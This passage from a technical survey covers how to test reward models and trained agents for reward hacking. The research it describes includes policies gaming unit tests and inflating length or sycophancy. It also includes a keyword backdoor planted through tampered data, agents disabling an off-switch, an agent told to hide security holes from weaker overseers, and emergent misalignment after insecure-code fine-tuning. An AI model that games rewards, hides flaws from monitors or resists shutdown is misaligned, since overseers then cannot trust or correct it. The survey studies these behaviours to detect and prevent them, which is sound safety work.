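That remainder doesn't prove the reward model has a fault. Human ratings are noisy. If noise makes up 20% of their variance, they would leave 20% of the variance unexplained even in a score that depended on politeness alone. The formula may also be too simple. "Thank you" is polite after a favour and sarcastic after an insult, but a formula that adds up separate features gives it the same value in both cases.

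A small remainder also does not prove that the reward model is sound. If the longer answers in the sample are also more polite, the politeness features will account for part of the effect of length. If all the answers are about the same length, a length bonus will explain hardly any of the variance, although a policy could later write much longer ones. The remainder is most useful for finding more candidates to test. The tester can read the answers that score far above the prediction, look for something they share, and build matched pairs to test it.

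Nadaf proposes a similar measurement that doesn't need a list of features in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature then makes its own contribution to the score, and the experiment would test whether a few features account for most of the score's variation on new answers. Nadaf hasn't run it. Even if it succeeded, someone would still have to work out what each feature means and whether it belongs to the concept. Dividing the score exactly among the network's layers has the same limitation, because knowing that the last layer contributed 5.6 points doesn't show whether those points have anything to do with politeness.

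### Repairing the reward model

He and colleagues repair a reward model by training it further. They take pairs of answers in which people preferred one, leave that one unchanged, and rewrite the other to include an unwanted behaviour such as padding. After checking that the preferred answer is still better, they train the reward model to rank it above the rewritten one. All three reward models improved on tests of bias, but some of the gain came from more training. On RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models score exploitable answers too highly, FsfairX rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, while training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data brought it to 74.8%.

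*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents CIRM, a method that leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. CIRM identifies neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five measures, such as answer length or the number of exclamation marks. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, CIRM sets those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values. The rest of the network then receives more similar inputs for two answers of different lengths.

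Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the weights w in the last step. They first train a sparse autoencoder in which particular features stand for seven named attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. One additional feature absorbs whatever changes all rewrites have in common, so that these don't contaminate the named attributes. For each attribute they then find the direction C in which the internal numbers tend to move with it, and subtract part of that direction from the weights:

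w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C.

With λ = 1, the new score is no longer linearly related to the attribute on the data they used to find C. They choose the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than two percentage points. For a new set of answers, the method selects up to four attributes to correct, without using data on which answers people preferred.

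The table shows accuracy before and after each repair. GRM is another open reward model, with 2 billion parameters. RM-Bench Hard contains pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style, and JudgeBiasBench contains answers that look better than they are.

| Repair | Reward model | Test of bias | General test |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench: 62.6% → 70.4% | JudgeBench: 58.6% → 60.3% |
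| He and colleagues | RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench: 69.0% → 74.5% | JudgeBench: 63.5% → 62.2% |
| He and colleagues | Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench: 75.8% → 76.6% | JudgeBench: 70.7% → 70.3% |
| Shinoda and colleagues | GRM | RM-Bench Hard: 45.7% → 47.6% | RewardBench: 89.0% → 89.1% |
| Shinoda and colleagues | FsfairX | RM-Bench Hard: 49.8% → 49.0% | RewardBench: 86.7% → 86.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Average of five | RM-Bench Hard: 52.5% → 60.8% | none reported |

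CIRM barely reduces general accuracy, but it also changes FsfairX very little. Where people had preferred the shorter answer, FsfairX's accuracy rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. Subtracting 0.001 points per character instead raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% where people had preferred the longer answer. However, when Shinoda and colleagues used CIRM with GRM to label training data for a Llama model, that model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 47.5% to 50.1%, although its answers didn't get shorter.

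BiasReducer has the largest gains. Its average improvement was 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench Hard, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench, and 18.0 on a third test, made of pairs in which people rejected an answer at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred. But average accuracy on the third test rose from 33% to 51%, which is about chance. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, so it can't detect overcorrection. Only the two-point limit on the held-out data protects general accuracy. In a small trial, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen policy on the edited RM-Mistral-7B. Its answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 after training on the original, and an independent judge model rated them slightly better.

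The method of He and colleagues could also overcorrect, because the padded answer always loses in their new training pairs. A retest should therefore look for effects in both directions, using pairs that were not used in the repair. It should include the pairs that differ only in politeness and also test attributes that nobody tried to correct. Reber and colleagues checked a reward model that the company NCSOFT had designed to reduce several biases in FsfairX, including its bias towards length. Double rewriting suggested that the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and that the new model may have begun to penalise complex answers.

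## Testing the reward under optimisation

Matched pairs, like other test data, cover only answers that somebody prepared. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that a reward can be accurate on a policy's typical answers but wrong about the high-scoring ones that selection picks out. Testers therefore have to optimise against the reward and examine the resulting answers before engineers use it for training.

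### How a small effect grows in training

Engineers usually train a language model for high reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀. The new policy π should maximise

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[r] is the average reward of π's answers and β sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gives.

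To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r, the quantity to maximise becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first part doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. In effect, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

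Suppose 10% of the original answers are long, and long answers score 0.12 more than equally polite short ones, as in the earlier matched pairs. Suppose also that length is independent of the rest of the score. The odds of a long answer start at 1 to 9. With β = 0.05, training multiplies them by exp(0.12/0.05), or about 11. The odds become about 11 to 9, so about 55% of answers are long after training.

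| β | Odds multiplied by | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 403 | 98% |

A lead of 0.12 looked harmless in the matched pairs because it corresponds to people choosing the longer answer only 53% of the time.

The formula can also set the tolerance for those pairs. If the household or company will accept long answers 15% of the time, the odds of a long answer can grow by a factor of up to 1.59. At β = 0.05, the largest acceptable effect is then 0.05 × ln 1.59, or about 0.023. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, ruling out a larger effect takes about 4,600 pairs, even when the average difference is zero.

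Real training may stop well short of π*, so these percentages describe what the policy would approach if training continued. They also rely on the independence assumption. If long answers tend to be better in other ways, their share will rise faster than the table shows, and it can rise even when length adds nothing to the score.

### Three searches, from mild to strong

The search that takes the least work is best-of-n sampling. The original policy generates n answers to each prompt, and the tester keeps the one with the highest reward, then repeats this for larger n. One large pool of answers is enough for every n, because the tester can average over subsets of each size. The KL divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

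Best-of-n is a weak test for small effects. If the rest of the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 answers scores about 3.2 points above average, but only about 14% of these top answers are long. A reward can pass this test at n = 1,000 and still produce mostly long answers after training with β = 0.05.

The next search uses short training runs at several penalties, including one weaker than the engineers plan to use. Each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so training can reach answers that the original policy would almost never write. The last search uses an adversary, a model meant to find answers that score highly for the wrong reasons.

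At each stage, the tester should measure the intended concept and the ground vocabulary separately from the reward. For politeness, people who had no part in training the reward model could rate the tone of the selected answers, while other checks record their length, accuracy and rate of refusals. If the reward rises while politeness stays level and length doubles, the reward has a fault. If politeness and length both rise, the tester still has to compare the change in length with the tolerance. *Whether or Where?* (2026) develops a diagnostic for the highest-scoring answers in best-of-n sampling. It also requires independent ground truth, partly because such a diagnostic could help someone exploit a weak reward model.

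A tester may also have to recommend a value of n for a deployed system that uses best-of-n. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the quality of the selected answers at each n from logged data. One of its rules picks the n with the highest lower confidence bound on improvement over the original policy, so it can pick an n with a smaller, well-measured gain over one with a larger but uncertain gain.

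### Where more optimisation stops helping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the curves that testers can draw from such searches. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human judgements at every point would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons for training and checking smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

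With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the small model's size and training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Under this formula, the score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

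In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. The KL penalty also worked like early stopping, since policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

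Later work extended the curves to other methods and to the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. These methods therefore need this test too. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

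Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K passes log M, further optimisation adds risk without adding much possible gain. Doubling the data supports only about 0.7 more KL divergence, and 500 times as much data supports about 6.2 more. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score followed √log M closely, both for best-of-n up to 8,192 and for the exponentially weighted policy π*. A formula with log M in place of √log M fitted their smallest reward model almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth.

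All of these curves show a single measure of quality, so something the gold score doesn't measure can change even if the score never falls.

### Reward models that passed a keyword test

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, give an example of such a change. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to link quality with a keyword. When a prompt contained "can you", the model was meant to give helpful, safe answers full of the word "AI" about half the time, and poor or harmful answers without the word the other half. They then had GPT-4.1 rank four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and trained a reward model on the best and worst answer to each prompt.

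In 41.2% of these pairs only the winning answer contained the keyword, and in 0.12% only the losing answer did. When two answers differed mainly in the keyword, GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79.4% of the time, so a preference for the keyword doesn't explain the gap. In a survey of 20 people who labelled answers from the same model, only the winning answer contained the keyword in 36.1% of pairs, and only the losing answer did in 1.3%.

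Under best-of-n with the new reward model, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 20% at n = 1 to 60% at n = 16. Reinforcement learning raised it to about 100%. The exponential formula also predicts about 100%, because the keyword added about 0.6 to the reward in matched pairs and the β used was only 0.001.

Hahm and colleagues then replaced this reward model with four independent ones and tested whether each scored answers higher for using the keyword "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar answers, one of which used the keyword often. All four reward models gave the answers with frequent keywords lower average scores. But in best-of-n sampling from the tampered policy, all four gave answers with the keyword higher average scores, and the keyword became more common as n grew.

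| Reward model | Matched pairs: with "AI" | Without | Policy's own answers: with "AI" | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 3.18 | 7.70 | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 8.96 | 10.53 | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 2.75 | 3.11 | 2.44 | 1.42 |

Both sets of scores are correct. In matched pairs, the keyword alone lowers Skywork's score by 4.5 points. But best-of-n selects on the whole score, and the policy's answers with the keyword were so much better that they still scored 31 points higher. The independence assumption in the length example fails here because the keyword was correlated with higher quality.

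A single-attribute test can therefore show that a reward model doesn't favour an attribute, but optimisation may still change how common that attribute is. The tester also needs answers from the policy that the engineers will train, and should compare how common each attribute is among the high-scoring answers and among all the answers. If an attribute is more common among the high-scoring answers but lowers the score in matched pairs, changing the reward model probably won't help much, and the engineers need good answers without the attribute.

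The size of the link between keyword and quality matters too. Best-of-16 raised the share of keyword answers from 11.0% to 33.2% when they were only slightly better than the others, but didn't raise it when both were about equally good. Hahm and colleagues built the link deliberately, and they say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces one. They tested the independent reward models only in best-of-n, up to n = 16. Long training might reverse the trend, because a policy that learned to write good answers without the keyword would score higher still.

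They also tested three reward models designed to resist exploitation, trained on the tampered data. With two of them, the keyword appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers during reinforcement learning, but the policies improved much less. A detector that looked for two separate clusters of answers was unreliable, and fewer than half of the prompts it flagged contained the trigger phrase.

### Training an adversary and an auditor

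A keyword test works only if someone already suspects the keyword. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a policy, the Hacker, to find exploits that nobody has identified beforehand. A frozen reward model scores the Hacker's answers, and the Hacker loses some reward when a second network, the Auditor, classifies an answer as exploitative. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input instead of the text, and it keeps training on the Hacker's latest answers.

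The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some high-scoring Hacker answers are good answers. Beigi and colleagues take the direction in the activations that leads from the rejected answer to the preferred one for the same prompt. They treat a Hacker answer as suspicious if it scores above the preferred answer but lies in a different direction. Their examples of honest answers are preferred answers from the original data that also did well on a separate measure of the task.

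After the game ends, ordinary training multiplies each answer's reward r by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine. The Auditor's ratings averaged 0.89 for 500 genuine answers and 0.21 for 500 exploits with almost the same reward. With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Retrained" means that the Hacker's answers went into retraining the reward model, with no Auditor.

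| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user who is wrong | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Games the unit tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The improvement only slightly reduced helpfulness in the first task, which was 78.6 with the Auditor and 79.2 with ordinary training. The Auditor was less useful for exploits unlike those it had trained on. Auditors trained on flattery or length were only slightly better than chance at recognising code gaming.

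The Hacker's answers are the most useful output for a screen, because people can check them against the written concept. The Auditor relies on stronger assumptions, since it needs access to the reward model's activations and a reward model that doesn't change during training. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss faults in the preference data. If people consistently preferred padded answers, padding lies in the preferred direction and looks genuine. The scaling also requires rewards above zero, because shrinking a negative reward raises it. Comparisons don't determine where zero is, so the engineers have to choose it before they use this method.

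### Spending a limited number of careful checks

Careful checks take more resources than the reward model, so the tester can't apply them to every answer during training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out where to use them when a policy learns to write code. A quick test accepts or rejects each program, and a full test suite reveals which accepted programs are hacks.

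In Li and colleagues' training method, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's effect on the policy depends on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. In a group of 16, a single accepted hack is 3.75 standard deviations above the average. If 12 answers are accepted, each is only 0.56 above it. Li and colleagues therefore check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted answers, until they have used up the budget.

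The penalty matters as much as the choice of group. Suppose an accepted program earns 3.5 and a rejected one 0.5, and every accepted program in a group is a hack. If caught hacks earn 0.5, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues give a caught hack 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5, which pushes the policy away from hacks as strongly as the unpenalised reward would have pushed it towards them.

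The experiment used programming problems and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that already hacked in 24% of its answers. With a budget for checking a third of the accepted programs, hacking fell to near zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. Checking groups in random order with the same penalty used almost twice as many checks and left hacking at 36% to 52%, compared with 53% with no checks. A budget of a tenth was too small, and hacking ended at 40% and 45% in two runs.

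The results assume that the careful check is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. For code, a full test suite nearly meets these assumptions. For politeness, the careful check would be a panel of people, and a policy trained against their verdicts could learn what they overlook. Li and colleagues also used only small models and 40 training steps, so they don't know whether hacking would return later.

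### Worse than the policy it started from

A tester needs a rule for deciding when the results of a search count as a failure. The theorems on hackability are too strict for this. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, gives a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The definition applies to any learned reward that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the situations and actions that the reference policy produces.

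In one simulation, self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of traffic. Higher speeds normally go with shorter journeys. But a policy trained to maximise this reward blocks the slip roads, which keeps traffic on the motorway moving fast while other cars wait to join.

They also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let g be the gain in proxy reward, with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Let χ² be the average, over what the new policy does, of how many times more often it does it than the reference policy, minus 1. Then

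change in true reward ≥ (g − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

With ρ = 0.8 and g = 1, the bound rules out hacking if χ² is below about 2.8. For comparison, raising the share of long answers from 10% to 55% and changing nothing else gives a χ² of 2.25.

The χ² in the bound compares how often the policies reach each situation, whereas the usual KL penalty compares their choices within a situation. The difference matters for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy rewards saving money on insulin, and slightly smaller doses eventually lead to very different glucose levels. The true reward was −73 thousand for the reference policy and −599 thousand after training on the proxy with no penalty. Training with a χ² penalty on choices gave −75 thousand, while a χ² penalty on how often situations and actions occur gave −48 thousand. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for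 a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt.

This definition suits a screen because the tester only has to judge whether the policy got worse. It doesn't replace measurements of the ground vocabulary. In the keyword experiments, judges preferred the answers more often as the keyword spread. If quality is the true reward, no hacking occurred under this definition, even though almost every answer ended up mentioning AI.

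Two later methods also use a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a human-written reward and adds a learned correction. Engineers train a policy on the current reward, ask people to compare its behaviour with the reference policy's, update the correction and repeat. When the original reward ranks a pair of behaviours correctly, the method keeps the correction close to zero. When the ranking is wrong, the method tends to lower the worse behaviour's reward rather than raise the better one's.

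If the household robot earns a bonus for an empty room, people would prefer a run in which the resident stays, and the correction would lower the reward for sending the resident out. Keeping the other rewards fixed resembles the aim of conservativeness, but it assumes that the rewards behind a correct ranking are themselves correct, which may be false. The method relaxes this assumption as training goes on. In benchmark tests, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, but a formula generated the preferences, so the tests don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes.

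Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build directly on the correlation definition. Many rewards have a correlation of ρ with the proxy, and the true one could be any of them. Liu and colleagues train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst. This gives the bound

change in true reward ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − g²).

With ρ = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 2, the newer bound guarantees a gain of 0.20, compared with 0.19 from the earlier bound. With χ² = 1, the smallest value possible when g = 1, the guarantees are 0.80 and 0.50. Both bounds rule out hacking when g² is greater than (1 − ρ²)χ², so the newer one gives a larger guarantee without covering more cases. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the earlier method.

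Neither bound covers behaviour that the reference policy never produces. The true reward for such behaviour could be arbitrarily low, because the correlation is measured only on what the policy does. The tester also has to estimate ρ from careful judgements of the reference policy's behaviour, and if the estimate is too high, both bounds will be too optimistic.

### What a finite search can miss

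Suppose one in a million of the original policy's answers contains a phrase that adds a full point to the reward. A pool of 8,192 answers has a 99% chance of not containing the phrase. But with β = 0.05, the exponential formula multiplies the phrase's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the best policy uses it in 99.8% of its answers. Even if the phrase appeared in only two in a billion of the original policy's answers, the best policy would use it in about half of its own. At that starting rate, random sampling would need about 1.5 billion answers to have a 95% chance of finding an example.

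Training runs and adversaries find rare exploits much faster than random sampling, but unlike random sampling, they don't provide an estimate of what they missed. A run that finds no exploit is evidence about the model, prompts and number of steps used, and a more capable policy may still find one. Given the theorems on hackability, when a run finds no exploit, the learned reward usually still disagrees with the true reward somewhere that is hard to reach.

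More searching won't reveal an exploit that the judges can't recognise. If the judges and the people who labelled the training data both mistake flattery for courtesy, flattering answers will raise both the reward and the politeness ratings. A search on customer-service prompts also can't detect broader changes in the trained model's character that appear only in other conversations.

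## Testing the trained agent for changes outside the concept

Training on a reward can affect the agent's surroundings, as when the household robot tidies well but breaks the vase. It can also change the agent's behaviour on unrelated tasks, as when a language model trained to be polite to customers starts giving bad medical advice. A search on the reward's own prompts covers neither effect. The two need separate tests, because detecting the first requires comparing states of the world and detecting the second requires comparing policies.

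### Choosing a baseline

A side effect is a difference from some baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that lose reward in proportion to this difference. It uses small simulated worlds, called gridworlds, to show how each baseline can be misleading.

The obvious baseline is the starting state. With this baseline, the guest's usual departure at six counts as a side effect, so the robot has a reason to keep the guest in. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. Under two of the three measures of difference that Krakovna and colleagues tried, agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt because eating it would be irreversible.

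The docked-robot baseline, in which the agent does nothing throughout, removes the reason to interfere with the sushi but creates a different problem. When an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would carry it to its destruction, the intact vase differs from the baseline, where it breaks, so the agent is penalized at every step. Several agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

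The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for each effect, so it gains nothing by undoing a rescue. But if it puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks only later. By then it would break even if the agent did nothing for that step, so the breakage is not penalized. The remedy is to simulate the agent doing nothing from then on, once after the action and once after a step of inaction, and compare the two futures. Even then, doing nothing can be a poor baseline. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty when measured against that crash.

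A tester who receives an updated robot can also use the previous policy as the baseline, running both versions in the same rooms. This isolates what the update changed, but it misses any fault that the two versions share. It also lets small changes add up. If the tolerance is two percentage points and each update raises the rate of broken vases by one point, ten updates will pass and the robot will be ten points worse. Comparing each update with the first approved version as well prevents this.

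### Reachable situations and attainable goals

The tester also has to decide how to measure the difference. The simplest measure is whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum score for any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same score as breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. Let R(x; y) be the agent's best chance of ever reaching situation y from situation x. If c is the current situation and b the baseline, the measure is the average over all situations y of

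max(R(b; y) − R(c; y), 0).

The tidy room has eight possible situations. Suppose the robot can bring about any of them, except that it can't mend a vase. Breaking the vase puts the four situations with an intact vase out of reach, so the measure is 4/8 = 0.5. With two vases there are sixteen situations, and breaking one vase gives 0.5 while breaking both gives 0.75. More damage now scores higher, but each further vase adds only half as much as the one before, so a robot that has already broken several has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the situations by how much people value them, which might correct this.

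The measure protects the guest less well. If the robot can send the guest out and let them back in, every situation is still reachable, so the score is zero. A version that discounts slow routes gives a small positive score in this case.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces situations with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task. Q(s, a) is the most the agent can expect to earn under one of them if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all the auxiliary goals, of

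|Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|,

where "no-op" means doing nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues divide this by the sum of the Q(s, no-op) values, multiply it by a constant λ, and subtract it from the task reward.

Suppose the vase stands in the robot's way, and the two auxiliary goals are to put the vase on the table and to return to the dock. Each gives a reward of 1 on completion, and γ = 0.9, so a goal that takes n steps is worth 0.9ⁿ. Doing nothing leaves both goals five steps away, counting the pause. Moving forward by either route leaves them six steps away.

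| | Do nothing | Go round the vase | Knock it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the vase on the table | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Return to the dock | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Penalty after scaling | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty for knocking the vase over is about 0.30 higher than the penalty for going round it. If the short route brings a reward of 1 after three steps instead of four, the robot gains only 0.07 from the earlier reward and about as much again from avoiding one step's penalty, so it goes round. Nobody had to list broken vases as a harm, but at least one auxiliary goal had to depend on the vase. If the only auxiliary goal were returning to the dock, both routes would have the same penalty.

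Turner and colleagues created each auxiliary goal by assigning a random reward to every state of the gridworld, so each goal depended a little on everything in it. They used 30 goals by default, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in the gridworld with the crate. The table shows which agents caused each side effect.

| Side effect | Agents that caused it |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
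| Bumping into a pacing person | No penalty |
| Disabling the off-switch | No penalty; relative reachability; AUP with the starting-state baseline, without simulated futures, or counting only losses |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Relative reachability; AUP with the do-nothing baseline |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with the starting-state baseline |

The full version of AUP, with the stepwise baseline and simulated futures, avoided all five. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because of cases like the off-switch. An agent that disables the switch can pursue nearly every goal better than one that gets shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass too if it used their baseline and absolute differences, so measuring the ability to achieve goals rather than reach situations probably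 mattered less than those two choices.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The gridworlds were tiny, the best agents planned with a perfect simulator, and exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of situations. When the penalty strength λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

The AUP penalty formula can be used both to prevent side effects during training and to detect them in testing. A tester could record a week of the robot's actions, calculate the penalty for each one, and review the actions with the largest penalties. These may well include clearing the floor, so somebody has to compare them with the effects that the screening document allows. If the engineers trained the robot with the penalty, the tester should draw a new set of auxiliary goals, because training has already reduced the penalty on the old ones.

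### Controlling the rate of violations

Language-model agents rarely come with Q-values for auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, therefore let any numerical score take their place, such as a smaller model's rating of how suspicious an action looks. ("Conservatism" here means caution.) The agent has its own score U for each action, and there is a default action a₀ that the designers consider safe. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

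U(s, a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The overseers don't have to agree on what is good. An action gets a large penalty whenever their scores for it differ from their scores for the default.

The designers choose a tolerable rate of violations, α, and the system adjusts λ after every action:

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one step in 20 is a violation.

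The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. If λ starts at λ₀ and ends at λ_T after T steps, then

violation rate = α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT).

The last term shrinks as T grows, provided λ can't rise forever. Above some level λ̄ the penalty outweighs any advantage, so the agent always takes the default action, which causes no violations, and λ falls again. It therefore never exceeds λ̄ + η, and

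violation rate ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T.

With λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 1 and η = 0.1, the excess over α is at most 11 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.1 points after 1,000. The proof requires that somebody observes every violation, that the default action is harmless, and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the default action. Future situations don't have to resemble current ones.

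Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough patch was the default. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a security hole, which the researchers had told the agent to hide. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch. Each copy saw only the patch and four random files.

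For comparison, the last column of the table shows how many issues would be solved by choosing at random between the thorough patch and the default, with the odds set to deploy the same share of vulnerable patches. These figures are calculated from the published rates.

| Target α | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved | Solved by the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
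| 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates are close to their targets, as the theorem predicts even for poor overseers. But the overseers' judgement added little, since the method solved only one to four more issues out of 300 than the coin would have. In this experiment, the agent avoided most vulnerabilities by giving up most of the benefit of the thorough patches. The overseers were more useful when the chance of a hidden vulnerability jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The method's violation rate stayed within about two percentage points of its target, while the rate for an adjustable majority vote rose well above it.

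The results were better in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations. In one game, an agent without oversight had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target violation rate of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. With a 5% target, the rate was 6.2% after only 100 steps, slightly above the target, and the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by always taking the safest action.

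A household could use this method to limit scratched furniture, but one fire in 20 evenings isn't an acceptable target. Overman and Bayati say the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also controls only what somebody records as a violation.

### Narrow training with broad effects

None of these measures would detect a change in how a model answers questions on other topics. Betley and colleagues (2025) found such a change, which they called emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the answers contained security holes that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The model gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't do this, so fine-tuning on code in general wasn't the cause.

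The reported rate of misaligned answers depends on the choice of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They trained one version of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, with two random seeds, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the completions from 0 to 10. They measured the effect as the difference in scores between the two versions. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it with both seeds.

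| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
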